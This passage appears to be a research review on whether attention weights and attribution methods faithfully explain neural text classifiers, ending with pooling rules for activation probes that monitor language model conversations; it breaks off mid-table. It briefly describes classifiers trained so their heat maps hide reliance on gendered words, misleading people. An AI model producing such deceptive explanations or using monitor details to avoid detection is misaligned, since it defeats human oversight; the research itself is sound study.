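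In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested four models that generate text: GPT-2, OPT and two LLaMA models. They increased the models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by adding a constant to these tokens' attention scores before exponentiation, in every layer and head. Average attention to the tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but the models did not get consistently better at using earlier context. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA model showed no effect, OPT showed a mixed effect, and the larger LLaMA model showed preliminary signs of harm.

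Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute more through the contents of their hidden states than through how much attention they receive. But the intervention was small compared with the near-total replacements in Jain and Wallace's search. In OPT, for example, average attention to the tokens at a distance of five positions rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only at that short distance, although the missing effects were at distances of 40 to 90 tokens. They also ran the LLaMA tests with only two random seeds.

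## Experiments that require one model to keep the alternative weights

Jain and Wallace searched for new attention weights separately for each text. But a trained network computes its attention weights from its parameters and the text, so alternative weights have to come from a single set of parameters that also works on thousands of other texts, including some that the network never saw in training.

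Training a new network can change the contents of the hidden states as well as the attention. If the network learns to store the evidence from "waste" at the position of "was", it can attend to "was" and still make good predictions. Meister and colleagues found that their trained networks lost accuracy when only the attention changed, but a new network trained to attend differently showed no such drop. They inferred that the new network probably redistributes information among its hidden states.

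Wiegreffe and Pinter designed four tests that use trained networks. They kept Jain and Wallace's LSTM architecture, used six of the two-class datasets, and measured F1 on the positive class, which is given here on a scale from 0 to 1. In their slides for the paper, they list three requirements for attention to be a faithful explanation: it should be necessary to the network, be hard to manipulate, and work out of context.

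### Equal weights from the start of training

The first test trains a network whose attention weights are always equal. The last column of the table comes from Tutek and Šnajder, who trained similar networks normally and made the weights equal only afterwards.

| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights in training | Loss | Loss when weights become equal after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
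| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 | Total (F1 falls to 0) |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 | 0.216 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 | 0.100 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 | 0.098 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 | 0.023 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets. They kept SST as a borderline case, although it lost almost exactly as much as 20 Newsgroups.

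The last column shows that a network can depend on attention even when the task doesn't require it. On 20 Newsgroups, a network that never learns attention weights does almost as well as one that learns them. But equalising the weights in a network that has learned them lowers the score by 0.098, because its other layers have adapted to them. The first test therefore measures whether the task requires attention, while a heat map is supposed to describe a particular network that uses it.

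### Eight random seeds

Two networks with the same design and training data usually end up with different attention weights, because training starts from random values. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured this normal variation by training eight networks from different random seeds and comparing their weights with the original network's. The weights varied surprisingly little on SST, but on Diabetes they varied widely for patients without the disease. Jain and Wallace's search had easily found very different weights for the same group.

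Wiegreffe and Pinter say this makes the search results less impressive. But if a new seed is enough to change such a patient's heat map, the map reveals little about which words in the summary count against diabetes, even though it correctly shows its own network's weights.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) found similar instability in a more controlled setting, where only some of the articles (words like "the") predicted the label. One network at first attended only to the predictive articles. This pattern did not persist over ten more training runs, and the network sometimes gave unpredictive articles more weight than expected by chance. Every run exceeded 97% accuracy.

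### Training a network to disagree

Seeds show how much attention varies by accident. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained networks to differ on purpose. For each text, the new network minimises

TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) − λ·KL(α′ ‖ α),

where ŷ and α are the original network's prediction and attention weights, and ŷ′ and α′ are the new network's. The first term penalises different predictions. The second rewards different attention, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σα′ ln(α′/α), which is large when the new network attends to tokens that the original nearly ignored. The constant λ sets the exchange rate between the two. For example, moving all the attention to a token with an original weight of 0.0001 gives a divergence of 9.2. If λ is 0.0008, that reward outweighs a change of up to 0.007 in the predicted probability.

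The table shows three values of λ for each dataset. When λ is 0, the network is trained only to match the original's predictions. The middle row shows the network with the highest F1 among those with an average JSD above 0.4. All figures are for test texts.

| Dataset | λ | Average JSD (maximum 0.69) | Average TVD | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.906 |
| IMDB | 0.0008 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 |
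| IMDB | 0.001 | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 |
| SST | 0 | 0.075 | 0.032 | 0.816 |
| SST | 0.000525 | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.823 |
| SST | 0.001 | 0.623 | 0.038 | 0.815 |
| Anemia | 0 | 0.056 | 0.008 | 0.936 |
| Anemia | 0.0005 | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.942 |
| Anemia | 0.001 | 0.576 | 0.030 | 0.938 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.779 |
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 |
| Diabetes | 0.001 | 0.646 | 0.051 | 0.690 |

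On IMDB, a single network reached an average JSD of 0.405 with a TVD of 0.014 and an F1 of 0.906, slightly above the original network's 0.902. With λ at 0.001, the JSD rose to 89% of its maximum and F1 barely changed. At a JSD of 0.691, where the two heat maps hardly overlap, F1 was still 0.888. Diabetes was much harder to manipulate: at a JSD of 0.646, F1 was 0.690, lower than with equal weights.

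These average TVDs exceed the limit of 0.01 that Jain and Wallace set for each text. But on IMDB, a network whose training did not reward different attention weights already had a TVD of 0.011, because imitation is imperfect. Raising the JSD from 0.043 to 0.405 added only 0.003 to the TVD.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of their trade-off curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they argue that searching text by text makes manipulation look much easier than it is. In the review with "brilliant and moving performances", that search put all the weight on one arbitrary token, while their trained network still gave several tokens weights above 0.1.

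Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, say the experiment shows that attention can't change significantly without affecting performance. That is roughly true of Diabetes but not of IMDB or SST. They also object that a network trained with a different objective is not the ordinary classifier that people want to explain. This objection does limit what the experiment shows, since ordinary training may never produce such a network. But Wiegreffe and Pinter had criticised Jain and Wallace for not showing that any model could produce the alternative weights, and their own experiment produced models whose attention weights are very different from the original model's.

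Tutek and Šnajder suspect that the experiment understates how much attention can vary while the predictions stay similar. The new network has to copy the original's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which may push it towards the same patterns in the data and hence similar attention. They also note that a high JSD could mean either a misleading heat map or a second good one. When they repeated the experiment with networks that also had to predict masked words, which ties each hidden state more closely to its own word, different attention generally came with larger changes in the predictions. This fits the idea that the new networks produce different attention by moving information between positions.

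The results vary so much by dataset that a general verdict on attention would be of little use. In AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter warn against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and encourage researchers to run the tests on their own tasks. Dangal and Shakya add that studies in this debate have mostly used encoder models for classification, so the results may not carry over to models that generate text.

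### The weights as guides for a simpler network

If the new heat maps are as good as the originals, they should be equally useful to another network. The remaining test checks this with a simpler network that processes each word without access to the surrounding words. This network learns its own token scores, but the experimenters supply the attention weights for every text, in both training and testing.

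The table gives F1 for four sources of weights. The adversarial weights come from the networks trained with λ = 0.001. The last row, calculated from the class sizes, is the F1 of a classifier that labels every text positive.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
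| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| (Always positive) | 0.330 | 0.777 | 0.666 | 0.665 |

On all four datasets, the simpler network performed better with the original LSTM's weights than with the weights it learned itself. On IMDB, the LSTM's weights let it perform as well as the full LSTM. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the weights capture some kind of token importance that isn't specific to one model.

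The adversarial weights were much worse on three datasets. On IMDB, the weights from the network with a JSD of 0.615 gave an F1 of 0.700, far below the score for equal weights and only slightly better than labelling every review positive. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not report the same test for the less divergent network, with a JSD of 0.405, so it is unclear how quickly the weights lose their usefulness as they diverge.

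Anemia is the exception, because the adversarial weights did as well there as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to most of the texts being positive and to positive texts tending to contain a few telling tokens that are hard to replace. As a result, the adversarial weights stayed closer to the originals, with a JSD of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 elsewhere. Neither reason seems sufficient. Labelling every text positive gives only 0.777, and a gap of 0.04 in JSD is small next to the difference between complete success on Anemia and near-total failure on IMDB. An average JSD also doesn't show whether the decisive tokens kept enough weight, which may be what matters here.

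### Where the information goes

The adversarial LSTM on IMDB predicts well with weights that are almost useless to the simpler network. This makes sense if the LSTM stores its evidence at the positions of uninformative words, where the simpler network can't access it.

Wen and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They first found that, across a dataset, the hidden states with the most attention usually carry the most information about an LSTM's output. They then repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training on seven classification datasets. The average JSD reached 0.664 on AG News, with a TVD of only 0.009, and 0.482 on IMDB, with a TVD of 0.021. But the rank correlation between attention and information fell by no more than 0.09 on any dataset. The adversarial networks attended to different positions, and those positions were informative in the new networks.

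Wen and colleagues ran two further experiments on how attention and information come to match. When they froze the hidden states and retrained only the attention layer, the correlation between the two stayed the same or rose slightly, so the attention layer can learn to find informative hidden states by itself. When they froze the attention scores and trained everything else, the correlation fell by between 0.16 and 1.32 on the classification datasets. The encoder apparently doesn't move information to the positions with high attention scores. In adversarial training the encoder and attention layer learn together, so they can both settle on new positions.

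Wen and colleagues describe attention as robust to this manipulation, which is true at the level of hidden states, but a heat map displays words. If two networks give nearly the same predictions and each attends to its own informative hidden states, yet they highlight different words, the highlighted words are a poor guide to where the evidence came from. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't connect the hidden states back to the input tokens.

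They also found that attention is less reliable when the weights in a text are close together, because their order then doesn't consistently follow the order of information. They could not get the adversarial training to produce different weights for question answering or sentence pairs, where shuffling experiments had already suggested that networks depend more on attention.

### Usefulness and faithfulness

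The guide test shows that the original LSTM tends to attend to words that are informative on their own, which is an advantage over the adversarial networks. It doesn't show that the original weights are more faithful, because each set of weights correctly describes how its own LSTM averages its hidden states, and the simpler network is a third model that neither set was meant to describe.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that using the adversarial networks to refute attention assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, an explanation method that gives different heat maps for two models with the same predictions must be unfaithful. But models can reach the same outputs by different computations, and then their explanations should differ. The adversarial experiment therefore shows that the attention weights can't be inferred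 from the predictions, but it doesn't show whether the weights are faithful to the network that produced them.

Weights can also be useful for the wrong reason, because an attention layer, like a selector network, could encode the class in its choice of words. If it put all its weight on "the" in positive reviews and on "of" in negative ones, the simpler network could classify every review correctly without using any word that expresses an opinion. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves more generally that a selector can encode the class by choosing at most one feature per example when the labels contain no noise. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) derives the exact conditions under which selections cannot leak information this way, and shows that existing methods do not meet them. There is no evidence that Wiegreffe and Pinter's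 LSTM used such a code, but their test would not have detected one, because the simpler network receives the weights at test time.

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, avoid this problem by showing explanations to a "student" model only during training. The student learns to imitate a BERT film-review classifier from its predictions and the 10% of words that an attribution method ranks highest. It then predicts the classifier's output on new reviews without highlights. With 2,000 training reviews, attention-based highlights raised a BERT student's agreement with the classifier from 92.6% to 95.2%, a larger gain than highlights from any of six other methods produced. Random highlights left agreement at 92.4%. Highlights that encoded the class by position, marking the first words of positive reviews and the next words of negative ones, lowered it to 88.3%.

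The results were less clear for an LSTM student without attention, trained on 4,000 reviews. Attention highlights raised its agreement from 71.1% to 78.1%, but random highlights raised it to 75.8% and the meaningless code to 77.4%. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on which words were highlighted. Pruthi and colleagues also tested 30 people, who predicted the classifier's output correctly 69% of the time after seeing attention highlights and 75% after seeing random ones. The difference was not statistically significant.

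An accurate explanation can also fail to help. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked a language model to predict another model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Telling it which sentence had most influenced the first answer raised the share of exact matches by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model, while naming the most influential token changed it by −1.1 to 0.6 points. The same attribution method produced both explanations, so the poor result for tokens may only mean that one token out of context gave the predictor too little information.

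Later researchers trained models whose attention misleads people. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the debate, describes classifiers that relied heavily on gendered words but were trained with a penalty that kept those words off their heat maps. People who saw the heat maps wrongly believed that the classifiers were unbiased.

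## How far explanations differ across methods, runs and models

Gradients, surrogate models and Shapley values often give different attributions for the same text, and even a single method can highlight different words when someone reruns it or retrains the classifier. These differences have separate causes, so the most informative experiments change the method, the random run or the model one at a time.

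### One model, several methods

Jain and Wallace judged attention partly by whether it agreed with gradients and leave-one-out scores. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) examined whether other methods agree with one another well enough to justify that test. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and an LSTM with attention on five datasets. For 500 test texts per trained model, they ranked all the tokens by attention and by five other methods, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ.

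Three of the methods were LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its value on a baseline input. The other two, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, approximate Shapley values. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. The table gives the average τ for film-review sentences (SST-2) and full reviews (IMDB). The last row averages all ten pairs that don't involve attention.

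| Methods compared | LSTM, SST-2 | LSTM, IMDB | DistilBERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and LIME | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
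| Integrated gradients and attention | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Average without attention | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

On the LSTM, two methods order about 86% of token pairs the same way, and attention is the outlier. On DistilBERT, they agree on about 59% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected by chance, and attention no longer stands out. The LSTM's average also falls to between 0.30 and 0.44 on the three tasks that compare two texts.

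The type of model probably affects how much the methods agree because models combine words differently. If a classifier added up one score per token, all five methods would give the same attributions for the same baseline. They diverge when tokens interact, as in "not good", and a pretrained transformer can make tokens interact in more ways than a one-layer LSTM can. High agreement may therefore reflect a simple model rather than good methods.

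Kendall's τ overstates some of the disagreement, as it did in Jain and Wallace's experiments. For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", nearly every method highlighted "technically", yet the average τ was 0.01.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong if they measure different things, as leave-one-out scores and Shapley values do for "ending" in "slow start, superb ending". But if both are used to find the single token whose deletion would lower the probability most, they can't both be right when they pick different tokens, unless there is a tie. The gap between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP is harder to explain by a difference in what they measure, because both are supposed to approximate Shapley values. On DistilBERT, at least one of them must often rank the tokens badly, although near-ties may account for part of the difference.

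Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its agreement with other methods, since nobody has shown that any of those methods gives the right ranking. They suggest asking people whether an explanation matches their intuition for the task, which would test the explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the model.

### Preferences for certain positions and words

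Some disagreement could come from the methods' own tendencies, such as favouring the first word or punctuation. To look for these, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer design, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. One dataset consisted only of full stops and commas, and another of punctuation marks that each appeared once per text. They trained each model with ten random seeds, and neither model did better than chance.

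For each of 1,000 test texts, they recorded the token each method ranked highest. A method with no preference would rank every position and every type of token first equally often. They measured how far each method departed from this with the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which here runs from 0 to 1. A method that always chose the same one of 20 positions would score about 0.92. The table shows position preferences on the dataset of full stops and commas, and preferences for particular marks on the dataset of unique punctuation.

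| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Type of mark, BERT | Type of mark, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gradients × input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

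Plain gradients had the strongest preferences on both datasets. In ModernBERT, they strongly favoured the start of the text. Across all three artificial datasets, position preferences were usually weaker in ModernBERT than in BERT, but preferences for particular tokens were usually stronger, so the newer model was not better overall.

Kamp and colleagues attribute the position preferences to the methods because the classifiers were trained on random labels, which were unrelated to token position. But the output of a classifier trained on such labels may still depend more on the first token. The classifiers can't be the only cause, though, because the preferences vary between methods applied to the same classifiers.

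In the same paper, the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position preference in all six combinations of dataset and model. The paper cautiously suggests that unusual explanations are more likely to be unreliable. However, when most methods spread their choices fairly evenly across positions, any method that doesn't will differ from the rest. The result is therefore weak support for trusting whatever most methods agree on, especially when several share the same calculation, as integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP do.

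In a second experiment, the classifiers had a real difference to detect. Each text joined three sentences that either all described a cause and effect or all didn't, and the dataset contained every ordering of each trio. Both classifiers exceeded an F1 of 0.98. A method with no position preference should place its top token equally often in the first, second and third sentence. For BERT, the top tokens fell slightly more often in the last sentence. ModernBERT's distances were only 0.01 to 0.03 for texts without causal relations, but reached 0.11 for texts with them. So position preferences also occur in classifiers that work well, although a test with three sentence positions can't detect a preference for particular tokens within a sentence.

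### Repeated runs of one method

Software usually estimates Shapley values from random samples, so the scores vary from run to run. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation with the model and input held fixed. They ran Kernel SHAP, a common estimator, five times for each case, using tabular data about people instead of texts. Each run filled in the absent features from a different random sample of 100 training examples, a sample size that SHAP's tutorials often use.

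The table shows how often the highest-scoring feature changed for one type of model, a transformer designed for tabular data.

| Dataset | Features | Cases where the top feature changed across five runs | Pairs of runs with different top features |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 67.7% | 42.9% |
| Arrhythmia | 278 | 54.8% | 36.0% |

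Explanations differed between runs even when the prediction was confident. In the German data, the model gave one loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. In one run, the main reasons were the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration. In another, they were savings, checking account status and credit history, so an applicant who wanted to know what to change would get different advice from each run.

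The scores themselves changed very little between runs. Measured by numerical distance, almost no pair of runs differed more than Hwang and colleagues' random reference model would predict. The rankings changed because many features had nearly equal scores, so a small error could reorder them. A list of the top three words might therefore change from run to run even though a heat map that shades words by score would look similar.

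Larger samples make repeated runs agree more often but take longer to compute. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, increasing the sample from 100 to 1,600 examples reduced the share of run pairs with different top-three features from 49% to 19%. Even with 100 examples, a single run over the 9,000 test cases took about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

Another way to make runs agree, which takes less computation, is to replace the random examples with 100 cluster centres that summarise the training data. This nearly eliminated the variation but changed what the scores measured, so runs can agree closely and still be wrong about the quantity the analyst wanted. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of these explanations had different top-three features from a calculation that used all the training data, compared with 6% of explanations that used random examples.

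A fixed baseline removes this source of randomness for text classifiers, but the estimator still has to choose which subsets of words to test. To isolate the effect of this choice, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) replaced absent features with zeros in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. They ran Kernel SHAP ten times per example on 20 LSTM classifiers of AG News articles and on small networks for three tabular datasets. The table gives the average Euclidean distance between the scores from two runs.

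| Dataset | Features | 25 samples | 50 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry Bean | 16 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 82,800 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 102,000 | 1,810 | 0.16 |
| AG News | 43 words on average | 64,800 | 334,000 | 6,390,000 |

The networks' outputs were probabilities, so distances in the thousands are numerical failures. They probably occur because there are too few equations for the number of unknowns, which is also why a single output doesn't determine its attributions. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model with one unknown score per feature, and each sampled subset supplies one equation, so the scores can't be determined with fewer subsets than features. In the tabular datasets, the failures disappear once the samples comfortably outnumber the features. For AG News, 100 samples were still too few, possibly because some articles are much longer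 than average.

Increasing the number of samples from the software's default of 25 to 300 reduced the average distance on AG News to 0.95, which is still large for scores that must add up to a difference between two probabilities. LIME was much more stable, at 0.05 with 25 samples and 0.01 with 300.

### Classifiers that differ only in initialisation

Even a perfectly stable method can give different explanations for two classifiers that make the same predictions. Zafar and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested this on four datasets with four pretrained encoders, including BERT and DistilBERT. For each of the 16 combinations, they trained two classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top of the encoder. The two gave the same prediction for 88% to 98% of test texts.

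For texts with matching predictions, explanations were compared by the Jaccard similarity between the 25% of tokens that each ranked highest. This is the number of tokens in both selections divided by the number in either, here multiplied by 100. Identical selections score 100 and random ones about 14. The same comparison was made between the first trained classifier and an "untrained" version of it, whose upper layers had random weights.

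| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 65 | 29 |

A similarity of 68 means that two selections share about 81% of their tokens, so the trained classifiers' explanations had much in common. But 68 is an average, and the explanations for some texts differed widely. For example, both classifiers judged a sentence beginning "at heart the movie is a deftly wrought suspense yarn" to be positive. Plain gradients highlighted "substance", "rather", "coloring" and "movie" for one classifier, and "heart", "suspense" and two pieces of "deftly" for the other. The only tokens in both selections were "at" and "yarn".

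More surprisingly, a trained classifier's plain-gradient attributions were as similar to an untrained classifier's as to another trained classifier's. The experiment's design explains at least part of this. Zafar and colleagues made the untrained version by keeping the first classifier's encoder and randomising only the layers above it, so those two shared an encoder, while the second trained classifier had gone through its own fine-tuning. The high similarity may come from the shared encoder and doesn't show that gradients are unaffected by what a classifier has learned.

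Zafar and colleagues also replaced tokens with an unknown-word symbol, starting with the highest-scoring, until the prediction changed. For BERT trained on SST-2, this took 22% of the tokens when they followed Kernel SHAP's ranking and 61% when they followed a random one. For the untrained classifier, it took 26% and 49%. They count SHAP's success on the untrained classifier as a failure, because they think an explanation should not do well on an untrained model. But a classifier with random upper layers still responds to some words more than others, and SHAP correctly identified those words. The result is better read as evidence that success on such a test doesn't show that a classifier has learned anything sensible.

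Müller and colleagues trained 20 AG News classifiers from scratch, with no shared encoder. The classifiers saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Their accuracy was 91 ± 1%, and the average Jensen-Shannon distance between two classifiers' outputs was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But their explanations varied widely under most methods and measures. Which methods agreed with each other also depended on the classifier. For each classifier, they ranked the ten pairs of methods by how much the two methods' top words overlapped, and the average τ between two classifiers' rankings was 0.67. Two methods that agree on one classifier therefore may not agree after retraining.

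### Identical labels with arbitrary gradients

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that a classifier's labels put almost no limits on its gradients. Suppose a function h labels an input positive when h(x) is above zero, and g is any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function. Then there is a function ĥ that gives every input the same label as h but has the gradients of g everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip around the decision boundary.

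The proof shifts g up by a constant where h is positive and down where h is negative, then joins the pieces inside the strip. Adding a constant doesn't change a gradient. For example, let inputs x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1, with h = x₁ and g = x₂. Outside the strip, define ĥ as x₂ + 2 when x₁ is positive and x₂ − 2 when it is negative. ĥ always has the same sign as x₁, so it gives the same labels as h. But the gradient of h is (1, 0), while the gradient of ĥ outside the strip is (0, 1), so a gradient heat map for ĥ there would highlight only x₂, which never affects the label.

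That heat map is correct about ĥ, whose output does rise with x₂. Readers are misled only if they take it to explain the label. Using integrated gradients can prevent this mistake if the baseline is on the other side of the boundary. For example, ĥ rises from −2 to 3 between (−1, 0) and (1, 1), and about 4 of those 5 units are attributed to the first input because the path crosses the strip.

In the theorem, only the classifiers' labels match. If two classifiers had the same scalar output throughout a region of inputs, their gradients there would match too. But two text classifiers could give exactly the same output for every possible text and still have different gradients at each one, because they normally receive only the embeddings of real tokens, which are isolated points.

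Black and colleagues compared trained networks as well as constructed functions, which don't show what ordinary training produces. On the German Credit data, networks of similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features.

### When the difference between models is real

Zafar and colleagues describe their paired classifiers as almost functionally equivalent, and argue that equivalent models should have the same attributions. But the classifiers agreed only on the labels of most test texts, and they may behave differently on other inputs. For example, if one relies on "superb" and the other on "ending", their attributions should differ. Zafar and colleagues mention redundancy, where different words in a text support the same label, as a possible cause of the differing attributions.

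A real difference is hard to distinguish from noise in the explanation. Hwang and colleagues compared the two by retraining the model with the explainer's settings fixed, then rerunning the explainer on a fixed model. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on their two small datasets, while rerunning Kernel SHAP changed them more on the two large ones. Someone who compares one SHAP explanation from each of two models may therefore be measuring mostly sampling error.

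Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, used explanation methods that give the same scores every time on a fixed network: plain gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation. They trained groups of 100 networks on three tabular and two image datasets, varying only the initial weights, only the order of the training data, only the units that dropout randomly disables during training, or all three. They kept networks whose accuracy was within a set tolerance, at most three percentage points, of the best network's. They then compared pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input, measuring how many of the top 5% to 25% of features the two explanations shared.

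Varying the initial weights generally led to less overlap than varying the data order or dropout pattern, although the gap was smaller for images. The number of equally good networks poorly predicted how much they disagreed. On the tabular data, varying the initial weights usually left the fewest networks within the tolerance, but those networks disagreed most in both predictions and explanations.

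Apicella and colleagues interpret low overlap as evidence that networks reach the same class from different features, but not as proof that their internal mechanisms differ. An analyst can check whether two text classifiers rely on different words by deleting the words on which their heat maps disagree from both classifiers' input. If the classifiers respond in the same way, they differ less than the heat maps suggest, at least in how they respond to deletions.

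Averaging over several networks makes explanations more consistent. Black and colleagues found that simple ensembles doubled, on average, the agreement between attributions on key measures. But the averaged explanation describes the ensemble and can hide what any single network does. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting the average along with how often each feature ranks near the top across networks.

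### Agreement on short and long texts

None of these studies reports agreement by text length. Kamp and colleagues' artificial texts all had 20 tokens, and the experiments by Hwang, Black, Apicella and their colleagues didn't use text. The closest substitute is comparing SST-2 with IMDB, since both cover film review sentiment but SST-2 consists of single sentences.

Neely and colleagues found almost the same agreement between methods on SST-2 and IMDB, at 0.71 for both with the LSTM and 0.18 and 0.19 with DistilBERT. Their IMDB sample excluded reviews of more than 240 tokens. Zafar and colleagues compared pairs of trained classifiers, averaging over the four encoders, and also found no consistent fall in agreement from SST-2 to IMDB. The Jaccard similarity was 63 on SST-2 and 67 on IMDB for plain gradients, 67 and 63 for SmoothGrad, 53 and 63 for integrated gradients, and 64 and 65 for Kernel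 SHAP.

The datasets differ in more than length, so this comparison can't rule out an effect of length on disagreement. A longer text has more free dimensions, so more attributions fit its output, but this need not increase disagreement because each method uses a fixed rule to select one. Length more clearly affects the computation needed to apply that rule, since Kernel SHAP needs more samples when there are more words to score.

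## Classifiers that pool token scores in language model monitoring

Companies that run large language models want to detect conversations that involve something dangerous, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. A probe can monitor for this more cheaply than a second language model that reads every conversation. It is a small classifier trained on the hidden states that the main model already computes. Many probes score every token and then pool the scores into one output. The developer chooses the pooling rule and can read every token score, so neither has to be inferred from the output. It is less clear whether a token's score describes that token.

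### Six pooling rules

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a language model's response could have serious real-world consequences. For each token, the probe takes the hidden state hⱼ from a middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B and calculates a score sⱼ = θ·hⱼ, where θ is a learned vector. They compared six ways of pooling the scores of a text with n tokens:

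| Rule | Pooled score |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ sⱼ |
| Maximum | the largest sⱼ |
| Last token | sₙ |
| Softmax-weighted | Σ wⱼsⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(sⱼ/φ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/φ) |
| Attention-weighted | Σ wⱼsⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(qⱼ) / Σₖ exp(qₖ) and qⱼ = θ_q·hⱼ |
| Rolling window | the largest mean of T consecutive scores |

A sigmoid then converts the pooled score into a probability. The softmax rule approaches the maximum as its temperature φ falls towards zero, and the mean as φ grows. The attention rule has the same form as the simple network that scored "slow start, superb ending", with separate learned vectors for the weights and the scores. The softmax rule uses one vector for both, so a token can get a large weight only by having a high score.

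Some probes, including those in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), pool the hidden states first and then score the result. The order makes no difference for the mean, but it does for the maximum. Suppose two tokens have hidden states (3, 0) and (0, 3), and θ is (1, 1). Each token scores 3, so the maximum score is 3. Taking the maximum of each component first gives (3, 3), which scores 6. Two classifiers that both use "max pooling" can therefore classify the same hidden states differently.

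### Accuracy on short texts

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on about 8,000 synthetic messages, mostly between 20 and 200 words long, and tested them on six other datasets with texts of up to 4,000 tokens. The attention, softmax and mean rules did best and differed only slightly. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, at over 0.95, but softmax was slightly ahead on the test data. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.) The last-token rule consistently did poorly. The maximum and rolling-window rules nearly matched the best rules on a set of medical dialogues, perhaps because the labels in that set depend on specific words.

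The best rule depends on where the evidence is. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares three of the rules on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the AUROC of the paper's logistic regression probes on data that differed from the training data.

| What the probe detects | Last token | Mean | Attention |
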